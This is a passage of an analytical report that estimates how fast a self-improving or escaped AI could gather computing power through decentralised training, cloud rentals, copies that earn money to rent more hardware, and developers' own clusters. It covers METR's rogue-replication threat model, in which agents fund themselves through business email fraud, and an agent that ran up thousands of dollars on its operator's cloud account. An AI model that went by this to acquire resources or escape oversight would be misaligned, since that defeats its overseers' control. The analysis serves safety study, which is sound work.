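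Independent copies can still help improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and a training program adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts can be most of the work, and scattered machines can do it separately. They can use a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so they don't have to sit idle while they wait for new weights.

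Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, used more than 800 scattered machines in its INTELLECT-2 run to generate attempts for an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Epoch AI reports that these machines supplied four times as much compute as those updating the weights. A self-improving AI could divide its hardware in the same way, using a good cluster to update the weights and many weaker machines to generate attempts. However, Prime Intellect ran the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting, even though it had the software to scatter the work.

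### One model across many machines

When a model does not fit on one machine, its operator can split the model's layers among several machines, which run them in sequence. Suppose there are 20 machines and each transfer between them takes 50 milliseconds. To produce one token, each machine passes its result to the next, and the last sends the chosen token back to the first, which needs it to start on the next one. The 20 transfers take one second per token, on top of the computation time.

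At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes about 17 minutes, and a 10,000-token train of thought takes nearly three hours. Commercial services in data centres usually produce tens or hundreds of tokens per second for each user. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the latency between machines in a training cluster at under ten microseconds, so 20 trips there take less than a fifth of a millisecond.

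Volunteers have for years run models split across machines over the internet. BigScience's *Petals*, a system in which each participant loads part of a model, generates up to six tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model and up to four with a 180-billion-parameter one. Six tokens per second leaves 167 milliseconds per token, enough for about three 50-millisecond trips between machines, so that speed requires a short chain or machines that are near each other. Compressing the weights shortens the chain. If they shrink to a quarter of their size, the model fits on five machines instead of 20, and the minimum time per token falls from one second to a quarter of a second. Some systems also use a small model to predict several tokens ahead and the large one to check them all in one pass, which can increase speed by a further small factor.

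A slow chain of machines can still do a lot of work in total, because each machine can work on other streams of text while one is travelling between machines. Bandwidth then limits the total. If a large model passes 32,768 one-byte numbers between neighbours for each token, a gigabit connection can carry about 3,800 tokens per second, shared among thousands of streams, and a 60-megabit home connection can carry about 230. An AI spread out like this could read thousands of documents at the same time, but it would be very slow at a problem where each step depends on the one before.

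### Why training usually needs one cluster

In the standard way of training on many machines, every machine has a copy of the same weights and works through its own share of the data. It calculates how each weight should change to improve the outputs, which gives a set of proposed changes called the gradient. The machines then average their gradients, apply the result and begin the next step together. A run may take hundreds of thousands of steps.

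Epoch AI estimated the communication time for training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections. At 60 megabits per second, sending and receiving one set of gradients at 32 bits per parameter takes about eight days. Training needs about 235,000 of these exchanges, so communication alone would take roughly 5,000 years.

Unreliable machines are a separate problem because all the participants must finish a step before any can start the next, so one slow or missing computer holds up the rest. Interruptions are common even in a well-run cluster. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. An operator who owns the cluster can replace the faulty part and restart from a saved version. But home computers may disconnect every few minutes, and a run that had to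 restart each time would make little progress.

### Training with less communication

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, reduces the traffic by letting the sites work alone for longer. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023. Each of *M* sites starts with the same shared weights, θ, and trains on its own data for a fixed number of steps without contacting the others. Site *m* ends with slightly different weights, θ*ₘ*, and calculates the difference between the two. The sites then average their differences:

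Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (θ − θ*ₘ*)

The system uses this average to update the shared weights. It also carries over part of the previous round's change, which works better than simply averaging the weights. Every site then receives the new weights and begins another round. If each round contains 500 local steps, the sites communicate 500 times less often than if they synced after every step. The original experiments found that this reduced performance only slightly.

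Later versions reduce the traffic in other ways. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) sends updates as four-bit numbers while the chips continue to train, and splits the weights into parts that the sites exchange at different times. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, sent only the 64 largest changes from each block of 4,096, at two bits each, which made each update about 146 times smaller than a full 32-bit gradient. Each site saved the changes it left out and added them to later rounds.

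Using 30 local steps per round and 146-fold compression would cut the 5,000 years of communication in Epoch AI's example to a little over one year. Longer rounds or a better connection would cut that to weeks. But every DiLoCo site holds a complete copy of the model, and at 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with 671 billion parameters takes 10.7 terabytes of memory. No home computer has that much GPU memory. Low-communication training can link data centres to train a frontier-sized model, but it can't by itself make gaming cards useful for that.

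The method also becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ordinary training on the same amount of data, using models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. For the largest model, two sites gave a slightly lower loss (a measure of prediction error) than ordinary training, four gave a loss 0.3% higher, and eight gave a loss 1.1% higher. For the smallest model, the loss with eight sites was 3.9% higher, so the penalty shrinks as models grow.

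These small percentages matter because reducing the loss by 1% can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimated that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If the same pattern held up to 10,000 sites, the run would need six times as much compute as a centralised one, though nobody has tested this with anywhere near that many sites.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that suits machines that join and leave during training. A central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready and does not wait for the rest. The team tested it by starting with four groups and at times using spare chips to raise the number to 16, while keeping the total amount of calculation constant. Training took 62% as long as it did without the extra chips, compared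 with 80% for ordinary training with the same extra chips. When the number of groups only doubled, ordinary training was no faster because moving the model to the new chips used up the time saved.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used the same method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of two to five gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, while ordinary training needed 198. An AI that controlled several data centres would therefore not need special cables between them to train one model.

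### Splitting the model during training

Developers can also split a model into a chain for training, which lets them use machines too small to hold the whole model. The machines must then exchange intermediate results for every batch of text, which is much harder than exchanging occasional updates. Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, compresses these results about a hundredfold. Machines training a larger model spend a greater share of their time computing, because widening the model's layers increases the traffic between machines in proportion to the width, but increases the calculation inside each machine with the square of the width.

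A group of 330 contributors trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days, mostly on consumer GPUs. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven stages and assigned each contributor one stage. Training continued at about 170,000 tokens per second even as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Per unit of computing power, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a centralised system with H100s. The run was not fully open, because the company ran some of the machines itself, checked newcomers' speed and connection, and made them wait in a queue while they downloaded the current weights.

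*Orion-100B*, by Cruz, describes a 2026 attempt to train a much larger model, with 100 billion parameters. The company Macrocosmos divided the model among 48 individual A100s, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, at five sites in the United States. During the training phases, it ran at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days to save money, so the run tested the method but did not produce a useful model.

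### The largest internet runs

The table compares these runs with INTELLECT-1, an earlier Prime Intellect model. The fourth column gives each run's total training operations, estimated at roughly six per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Machines | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 sites with 8 H100s each | Computing 82% of the time |
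| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 sites with 8 or more B200s each | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs | 63% of a centralised system |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s at 5 sites | 65% of co-located chips |

The first two efficiency figures measure the share of time the chips were not waiting for the network, while the other two compare the speed with that of a centralised system, so 94.5% and 63% are not directly comparable. Covenant-72B is the largest completed model in the table by parameters and compute. The company 0G cites a 107-billion-parameter demonstration of its own DiLoCoX system in 2025, but describes DiLoCoX as a training framework, whereas Covenant-72B is a finished model.

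Covenant-72B works about as well as centrally trained models of its size from a few years earlier. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, scored 65.6% but did better on several other tests. *ImportAI 449* (2026) described the model as one that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but seemed rather old-fashioned in 2026.

A single modest cluster can supply more compute than any of these runs used. The Marin project planned to train its 535-billion-parameter model in about three months on 11 Nvidia systems with 792 GPUs in all. The run would take 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). That is almost six times Covenant's total. At the end of 2025, leading companies' models, such as xAI's Grok 4, had used about a thousand times as much compute as the largest internet runs, according to Epoch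 AI. Meta has since built the first phase of a gigawatt-scale cluster for its Muse models, as *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes.

Epoch AI found that the computation used for training over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, training runs over the internet would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted this would happen, and evidence from 2026 offers some support for that doubt. Another 20-fold increase would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ operations, but Covenant-72B used less than a tenth of that.

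Epoch AI's main reason for doubt was that volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. It was optimistic about bandwidth, and thought that combining known methods could make much larger runs feasible. In the bonanza argument, however, the AI is unusually good at gathering chips. If such an AI existed, the record of decentralised projects would be a poor guide to how much hardware it could use, although it would still lose efficiency as they do.

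### Which machines suit which use

Company networks and home networks are both "distributed", but they are very different places to train an AI. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates large companies that train across several of their own clusters from communities that train over the internet. For large companies, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlined a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Distance alone is therefore not a serious obstacle if each site is large and well connected to the others.

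| Machines | Independent copies | One large model, split up | Training a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Models of any current size | Fast within one site | Frontier models |
| Scattered servers with eight data-centre GPUs | Medium-sized models, or large ones after compression | Slow for each stream | Up to 72 billion parameters so far |
| Gaming cards | Small models | Slow, with long chains | 8.6 billion parameters so far |
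| Ordinary PCs and phones | Very small models | Impractical | Little use for large models |

Most of the world's AI compute is in the first row, so the limits of home networks affect little of the total. But they make the ordinary PCs that Yudkowsky imagined in 2008 much less useful, since those PCs could run only models far smaller than the leading ones. To think faster or train a successor, an AI would need data-centre hardware, preferably in large blocks.

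Even then, training takes time. Suppose an AI obtained 160,000 H100-equivalents that would normally run at 30% of their theoretical 8-bit speed. If scattering the machines reduced their efficiency to 63% of normal, as in the Pluralis run, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. That is close to the compute that Epoch AI's comparison implies for Grok 4. If the sixfold penalty for 10,000 sites also applied, the run would be equivalent to a centralised one of about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Both figures assume that methods so far used with a few hundred chips would work with a few hundred times as many. An AI that improved itself by training successors from scratch on this hardware would therefore need months for each generation, unless it found much more efficient methods. Reinforcement learning on an existing model, or better software around it, could produce gains sooner.

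## How fast could an AI rent or buy computing power?

At an illustrative rent of $2.50 per GPU-hour, one H100 would cost $60 a day, and 100,000 would cost $6 million a day, or about $2.2 billion a year. A 100-day training run on 160,000 H100s would use 384 million GPU-hours and cost $960 million. Renting one per cent of the world's AI compute, or about 530,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, would cost about $32 million a day. A small project using 16 H100s would pay less than $1,000 a day and could rent ten times as many for under $10,000 a day.

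### Prices and availability in late 2026

An H100 rents for slightly more than $2.50 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual deals stood at $2.74 in mid-October, while the median price in 36 advertisements was $3.53. Newer chips cost more. In early December, a B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, rented for $6.62 an hour on one price index and $8.92 on another, according to InternetUA's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026).

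| Price used | Per GPU-hour | 100,000 GPUs for a day | 100,000 GPUs for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | $2.50 | $6.0 million | $2.2 billion |
| H100, actual deals | $2.74 | $6.6 million | $2.4 billion |
| H100, advertised | $3.53 | $8.5 million | $3.1 billion |
| B200, lower index | $6.62 | $15.9 million | $5.8 billion |
| B200, higher index | $8.92 | $21.4 million | $7.8 billion |

A B200 does about 2.3 times as much 8-bit calculation as an H100, so renting one costs roughly $2.90 to $3.90 per H100-equivalent.

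Prices have risen most for customers who want machines at once. According to figures from the data company Silicon Data in *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a brief from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, the price of renting an Nvidia B200 without a contract rose 28% between May and November 2026. Prices rose 22% for one-year contracts and 14% for two-year contracts.

Yet some sellers had machines they could not rent out. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in November. Brokers suggested in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* that some AI startups had committed to more servers than they could use. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Anthropic had returned rented chips and that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 to about $11. New restrictions on Chinese companies'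 remote use of Nvidia chips freed more capacity. The head of one cloud company told reporters that perhaps a gigawatt would return to the market, which was a lot but not enough to cause a serious glut. A gigawatt corresponds to about 900,000 H100-equivalents at OpenAI's ratio of chips to electricity.

EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reported an explanation from Elon Musk that fits both trends. Musk said that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs that did not need fast networks, but that customers who wanted 1,024 or more GPUs with fast links could not find enough even at a premium. His company rents out such large clusters, so he had a reason to describe them as scarce. If he was right, an AI could easily have rented hardware that winter to run many independent copies of itself, but would have struggled to rent hardware to train a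 large successor.

### From an account to a contract

A small order takes minutes. On its sales page, *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand*, Massed Compute says its hourly GPUs are ready in about 90 seconds and entire physical servers in one to three days. The customer needs an account and a way to pay. An AI cannot sign a contract, so the customer has to be a person or a company, and the seller may check the customer's identity before accepting the order, as the law sometimes requires.

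The next obstacle is the quota, a limit on how many machines an account may run at once. Cloud companies set low quotas for new customers, probably because a customer can run up a bill in days that it can't pay. To get a higher quota, the customer asks the provider's staff, who may want to know what the machines are for and who will pay. An AI could spread its orders over many providers, but its machines would then be scattered, which would make them less suitable for training.

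A customer who wants thousands of GPUs in one place usually negotiates a contract for a year or more. Renting 10,000 GPUs for a year at $2.50 an hour each comes to $219 million, and the seller has to trust the customer to keep paying all year. A week-old company has no credit history, so it would probably have to pay a large part in advance. An AI that could pay the first week's rent might therefore still be unable to rent the GPUs.

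Buying chips makes sense for longer use. At $25,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $2.5 billion, not including servers, buildings or electricity. Renting a chip at $2.50 an hour costs as much as buying it after 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. Rents for newer chips cover their cost in about nine months, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief. But Epoch AI assumes that chips typically take three to six months to go from sale to operation, and a buyer without a suitable building and power supply could wait years. Buying chips is therefore too slow for a takeoff that lasts days or weeks, unless the AI's developer has already bought them.

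### Renting 51,500 GPUs in two hours

In November 2019, a team of scientists tried to rent as many GPUs as the three largest cloud companies could supply at one time. They needed them for IceCube, a detector at the South Pole whose sensors, buried in the ice, record faint flashes of light caused by particles called neutrinos. To interpret the flashes, scientists use GPUs to simulate how light travels through the ice.

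*Running a Pre-Exascale, Geographically Distributed, Multi-Cloud Scientific Simulation* (Sfiligoi, Wuerthwein and colleagues, 2020) describes software that requested machines from Amazon, Microsoft and Google in 28 cloud regions at once. About 65% of the eventual total were running after half an hour and 90% after about 70 minutes. The number of GPUs peaked at 51,500 after about two hours. The team then shut everything down, having used about 100,000 GPU-hours in a little over three hours.

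The scientists cannot disclose what they paid, but they estimated that the run cost just under $20,000 an hour at its peak. They based this on list prices for interruptible machines, which cost about a third as much as ordinary ones because the provider can take them back at any moment. The run also used some machines at the ordinary price, so the actual hourly cost may well have been higher.

Getting permission took much longer than getting the machines. The quotas at all three companies were far too low, and the staff who handled requests for increases said they had no authority to grant such large ones. The scientists spent what they called significant time reaching more senior people, and explained that they had the money, knew how to avoid overspending and had a worthwhile purpose. They also spent months testing their system on cheaper machines. The two hours measure only how fast a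 customer could switch machines on once it had prepared and been approved.

Even then, the team could not get as much computing power as it wanted. Its goal was the equivalent of 80,000 V100s, the best data-centre GPU then widely available (Wuerthwein, 2020, *Cloud Bursting GPU workflow in support of Multi-Messenerg Astrophysics with IceCube*). It got the equivalent of about 26,000, because many of the 51,500 GPUs were old and slow. Only 9,200 were V100s, supplying 35% of the computing power. Wuerthwein concluded that the three companies together were unlikely to have the target amount available on demand.

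Sfiligoi, Schultz and colleagues tried again in February 2020 without telling the cloud companies in advance. They rented about 15,000 of the more cost-effective GPUs on an ordinary Tuesday and held nearly all of them for six hours, according to *Demonstrating a Pre-Exascale, Cost-Effective Multi-Cloud Environment for Scientific Computing*. The day cost roughly $60,000, and they thought they could repeat it several times a week if they had the money. This is better evidence than the first run that an established customer can get machines without special arrangements, although the accounts may still have had the higher quotas from that run.

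In a later test, the team got cheaper computing by renting fewer GPUs at a time over two weeks. *Expanding IceCube GPU computing into the Clouds* (Sfiligoi, Wolter and colleagues, 2021) reports a bill of about $58,000 for roughly three times as much computing as the February run. An AI in a hurry would have to give up such savings.

Sfiligoi, Schultz and colleagues report in *Pushing the Cloud Limits in Support of IceCube Science* that the cloud companies also charged over $80 to send a terabyte out over ordinary connections. An AI with 5 terabytes of weights would have paid at least $400 to send a copy to another company's data centre, which is small compared with the rent of the eight or more servers needed to run it.

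The market has since grown far beyond the scale of this test. The first run had about 380 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second available at its peak. About 5,700 H100s, or 0.01% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026, can match that, and they would be much faster at the lower-precision arithmetic that AI models mostly use. Renting as much computing power as the scientists did would now cost about $14,000 an hour. It is less clear whether anyone could still rent nearly everything on offer within two hours, because the big AI developers now reserve so much capacity in advance.

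IceCube's simulations were also well suited to scattered machines. The software restarted any simulation that the provider interrupted, and each ran on a single GPU, typically for 25 minutes to a few hours, without communicating with the others. In that last respect, they resemble independent copies of an AI more than a training run.

### How a large buyer raises the price

Unlike an order for 100 GPUs, an order for a million raises the market price. Most machines are already in use, so the buyer must offer more than those machines are worth to their current customers.

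To see the size of the effect, suppose that 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026, about 2.65 million H100-equivalents, is available without a long contract. Suppose also that other customers are fairly reluctant to do without it, and cut their use by only about 0.5% when the price rises by 1%. If a new buyer takes a fraction *f* of this market, the price rises by the following factor:

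new price / old price = 1 / (1 − *f*)²

The exponent is 2 because it is 1 divided by 0.5. For 100,000 H100-equivalents, *f* is about 4% and the price rises by 8%. For a million, *f* is about 38% and the price rises to 2.6 times what it was. The buyer would then pay about $155 million a day, instead of $60 million at the old price. Both starting assumptions are guesses, but they illustrate why the cost of a very large purchase rises faster than its size.

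A buyer can avoid taking machines from other customers by waiting for new chips. If sales grew at the rates Epoch AI estimated, chipmakers sold about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 90,000 a day. A buyer who got one per cent of that output would receive 330,000 in a year. The first 100,000 would take about 110 days, plus installation time.

### Copies that pay for more copies

Money seems to limit all of this, and an AI might earn it. Copies of the AI could write software, answer customers or trade, and use their earnings to rent more GPUs, on which more copies could earn more. Suppose that every dollar spent on rent brings in *r* dollars by the end of a payment cycle, and the AI spends all of it on the next cycle's rent. If it starts with a budget of *B*₀, its budget after *n* cycles is

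*B*ₙ = *B*₀ × *r*ⁿ

If the budget is multiplied by *r* each cycle, it doubles every ln 2 / ln *r* cycles, where ln is the natural logarithm. With *r* = 1.5, it doubles about every 1.7 cycles. Growing from $10,000 to $100 million, a factor of 10,000, takes ln 10,000 / ln 1.5, or about 23 cycles.

| Return on each dollar (*r*) | Cycles to double | Cycles to grow 10,000-fold | If paid weekly | If paid monthly |
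|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 14.2 | 189 | 3.6 years | 16 years |
| 1.1 | 7.3 | 97 | 1.9 years | 8 years |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 23 | 23 weeks | 23 months |
| 2 | 1 | 14 | 14 weeks | 14 months |

How fast an AI could expand its computing power from its earnings depends as much on how soon customers pay as on the return it earns. Many business customers pay a month or more after being invoiced, while the cloud bill may come due sooner. An AI with a very profitable service could therefore take years to grow if its customers pay slowly, and one that makes modest profits but is paid daily could overtake it.

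At $2.50 per GPU-hour, an AI could rent about 24 GPUs with $10,000 a week and about 238,000 with $100 million a week. Under favourable assumptions, the loop could supply this 10,000-fold increase in about five months. Yudkowsky imagined an increase of that size in five minutes, which would require another route.

Yudkowsky's idea of using half the rented machines to pay the bills is harder than it sounds. If a fraction *a* of the machines do paid work, and each earns *r* dollars per dollar of its rent, then each dollar the AI spends on rent brings back *a* × *r* dollars. With *r* = 1.5 and *a* = ½, that is 75 cents, and the budget shrinks by a quarter every cycle. The AI would need to earn more than twice the rent on its working machines to keep the other half for self-improvement and still grow. Otherwise, it has to put off most of its self-improvement until it has finished growing.

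An AI that owned chips could use a simpler version of the loop by renting them out. If nine months of rent really covers the cost of a chip, and the owner continuously spends the income on more chips, the stock doubles about every six months. Even ignoring electricity, buildings and delivery times, multiplying the initial investment by 10,000 would take about seven years.

### What would break the loop

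In the example with *r* = 1.5, each GPU earns $3.75 an hour and costs $2.50 an hour to rent. Narrowing this gap slows growth sharply. If rents rose by 28%, as they did for B200s between May and November 2026, and earnings stayed the same, *r* would fall to 1.17 and the 10,000-fold increase would take 58 cycles. If earnings also fell by a tenth, *r* would be about 1.05 and the increase would take more than 170 cycles.

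Something like this squeeze happened in 2026. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the prices customers paid for tokens moved in the opposite direction from GPU rents. 中财网 pointed out that with rents up and token prices down, companies that rent GPUs need to earn more from them to break even. An AI copy that sold its work by the token would face the same problem.

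Competition would probably keep *r* close to 1 for any widely available model. If running such a model on a rented GPU reliably earned 50% more than the rent, ordinary companies would do the same on a large scale until pay for the work fell or rents rose. Copies of a stolen commercial model would have to compete with its developer, which can offer the same work with customer support and a good reputation. An AI that could do valuable work no other system could do would escape this competition for a while. The loop is therefore more plausible for an AI that is already more capable than its rivals than for one that needs the extra hardware to catch up.

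Demand also limits growth. In the last cycle of the example, the AI would have to sell $150 million of work in a week, equal to $7.8 billion a year. It would need far more customers than the few required to sell $15,000 of work a week, and it would have to handle contracts, complaints and tax returns. Customers also usually take longer to make large purchases, and the copies would begin to compete with each other. Growth at a constant *r* is most believable in the early cycles, when the AI's earnings are too small to affect prices. Those cycles alone could still take a project from 24 GPUs to a few thousand.

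### METR's estimate for fraud

An AI that ignored the law would have other sources of income. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described how AI agents outside anyone's control could make money and use it to obtain hardware for more copies of themselves. One possible source of income was business email fraud, in which criminals deceive companies into sending them payments. METR estimated that agents which captured 5% of this market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It saw no decisive barrier to the agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

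At $2.50 an hour, $100 million would rent about 4,600 GPUs for a year. The same amount would buy 4,000 H100s at $25,000 each. An AI with an income of $300 million a year could rent about 13,700 GPUs. If each copy needed two or three H100-equivalents, as in the earlier example of an escaped model, those GPUs could run about 5,000 copies.

The 5% share is an assumption about how well agents would compete with human criminals. To buy hardware with the money, the agents would first have to keep it, and banks sometimes freeze or recover stolen payments. They would also have to maintain their share after companies responded to the increase in fraud with new precautions. Hardware sellers, who could check a customer's identity and business, would have to accept the money. The income would arrive over a year, so it would pay for steady growth rather than a sudden jump.

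The world's stock of AI compute has grown about eightfold since METR published its estimate. The 13,700 H100-equivalents that the fraud would support were about 0.2% of the total in late 2024 and less than 0.03% by the end of 2026. But models have also become much more capable, so each copy could probably earn more, and agents now routinely handle long tasks that few could finish in 2024. Whether 5% of the fraud market is now too high or too low depends on how much the same improvements have helped defenders.

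### What happened when agents could spend money

In May 2026, an AI agent ran up a cloud bill of $6,531.30 in about a day, according to a first-hand account by Lan Tian (2026), *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. DN42 is a network where hobbyists practise the technology that connects the internet's large networks. The agent asked DN42's administrators to help it join, and said its operator wanted an index of the network and had given it access to an Amazon cloud account. Members of the network argued with the agent, teased it and fed it misleading information. The operator shut it down after 24 hours because of the cost.

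The operator blamed the bill on the agent repeatedly using the same setup instructions, which created duplicate machines each time. The operator later said Amazon had reduced the charge to $1,894. Kelly, who described the case for the software company Waxell, noted that the story depends on Lan Tian's account and the operator's own statements. The operator also asked the network's members for cryptocurrency donations, which gave them a reason to exaggerate, and one member had suspected a scam from the beginning.

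If the account is accurate, the agent spent about $272 an hour, enough to rent 109 GPUs at $2.50 an hour each. It did not need to pass an identity check or negotiate a quota, because its operator had already opened the account and supplied a way to pay. It also had no plan to earn the money back, and much of what it rented was useless to it. The IceCube scientists had a similar accident on a larger scale. During their shutdown, errors in some cloud regions started thousands of unwanted machines, which the scientists had to stop by hand.

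Automatic spending limits may react too slowly to prevent such bills. InfoQ (2026) cited an engineer who warned that Amazon's budget controls can take hours to respond to a burst of spending from a stolen account key, which is long enough to run up a $14,000 bill. These are large sums for one person, but renting 100,000 GPUs costs $14,000 every three and a half minutes.

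## What if people supply the computing power willingly?

A large AI developer could willingly supply a promising system with machines, as the DN42 agent's operator did, but in far greater numbers. It could move its own chips from other work within hours or days, rent existing machines within days or months, or build new data centres over months or years. Investors and governments could help pay for the rentals and construction.

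### Moving chips the developer already has

In a well-connected data centre, copying a 5-terabyte model to new machines takes a few minutes, so deciding to reassign chips will usually take longer than reassigning them. A fleet with several types of chip is harder to use. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. An AI written for one type of chip could not use the others without similar software.

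Anthropic probably made a fast move of this kind on 6 May 2026, when it doubled, with immediate effect, how much subscribers could use its programming agent, Claude Code, in any five-hour period. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes the increase to the SpaceX deal and other recent ones, but the SpaceX machines were not due until later that month. At least some of the extra work therefore presumably ran on machines Anthropic already had, though the company did not say how much.

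SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, had moved much more. The software developer Simon Willison quotes posts in which Musk said he was willing to lease out the Colossus 1 data centre because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2. The move freed more than 220,000 GPUs, but Musk did not say how long it took.

Moving chips away from paying customers is expensive. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $184 million a day. A company of that size would lose roughly that much revenue every day if it gave all its machines to a self-improving AI. It might accept that loss for a week but would be unlikely to accept it for a year.

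But the AI's gain could be very large. Suppose a developer has 1.19 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic's estimated total at the end of 2025, and lets the AI use only 1,600 of them. Giving it the rest would multiply its compute by more than 700, perhaps within days. Of the lawful routes, this comes closest to Yudkowsky's bonanza, but it requires managers to keep a promising system on about a thousandth of their machines and then suddenly change their minds. They might do so if they had restricted the system for safety and came to trust it, or if a rival was catching up.

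### Renting and building

The SpaceX deal also shows how quickly computing power can be rented. Anthropic announced on 6 May that it would get all of Colossus 1 within the month, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) assumes that Anthropic was using the site by 1 June. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at 276,000 H100-equivalents, which is 23% of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025 and about as much as the company would add in eight weeks if its compute grew fourfold a year. Anthropic grows so fast by making deals like this one, so the gain was part of that growth rather than an addition to it.

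The contract soon expanded. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings to the US financial regulator. In June, the price was $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs at two sites, or $5.27 per GPU-hour. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which it expected to do in December, seven months after the first announcement. At the June price per GPU, that would pay for about 800,000 GPUs.

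Anthropic could rent Colossus 1 so quickly because Musk's company had already built it. Construction began in April 2024 in a former Electrolux factory. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 100,000 H100-equivalents running in early September, a little over four months later. It reached 200,000 in February 2025 and 276,000 in July 2025, at a total cost of $12.9 billion. Estimated capacity then fell to 209,000 for part of that autumn while builders replaced cooling equipment.

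Larger projects take longer. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon is for up to five gigawatts, and nearly one gigawatt was due by the end of 2026. Another five gigawatts from Google and Broadcom will start to arrive in 2027. Forlini reports that Anthropic has also committed $125 billion to $150 billion to capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.

### Karnofsky's copies

Karnofsky's argument that the hardware used for training could go on to run several hundred million copies of an AI for a year rests on two assumptions in the footnotes to Cold Takes. Training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second:

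10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of work

Karnofsky chose these figures for an AI that arrives around 2036, and today's training runs are far smaller. A run of 10³⁰ operations would take a year on all 53 million H100-equivalents that the world has at the end of 2026, if they ran at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed. The compute used to train Grok 4 in 2025, roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, could run about 160,000 copies for a year, by Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy needs. Newer models have probably used more training compute.

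The running cost is also a guess, but the number of copies can be estimated without it. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running it takes about two. If a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, the same compute could therefore produce three times as many, or 90 trillion, once the model is finished. A copy that writes 50 tokens per second without a break produces about 1.6 billion a year, so 90 trillion tokens is enough to run about 57,000 copies for a year, or about 200,000 at once for 100 days.

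The true number could be several times higher or lower. Chips usually run below their training efficiency when they generate text, and agents spend much of their capacity reading. If running the model were a fifth as efficient, the 57,000 copy-years would fall to 11,000. Reinforcement learning raises the number, because it adds to the training compute without increasing the compute needed to run the finished model. If it doubled the training compute, the number of copy-years would double too.

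Karnofsky's reasoning therefore holds up, but on current figures the workforce would be the size of a large technology company's rather than a country's. He expected the copies to increase their numbers by earning money to buy more hardware and by finding ways to run on less hardware.

Colossus 1 shows that a cluster built for training can be switched to running models. Musk's company built it to train its Grok models, and SpaceX now rents it to Anthropic, a competitor, which runs its own models there. Tom's Hardware reports that the cluster's mixture of chip generations made it inefficient for training but matters much less for inference. Other developers would probably use their freed clusters to serve customers or train the next model, so an AI trying to fill one with copies of itself would have to persuade its developer that the copies were worth more.

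### A government with $100 billion

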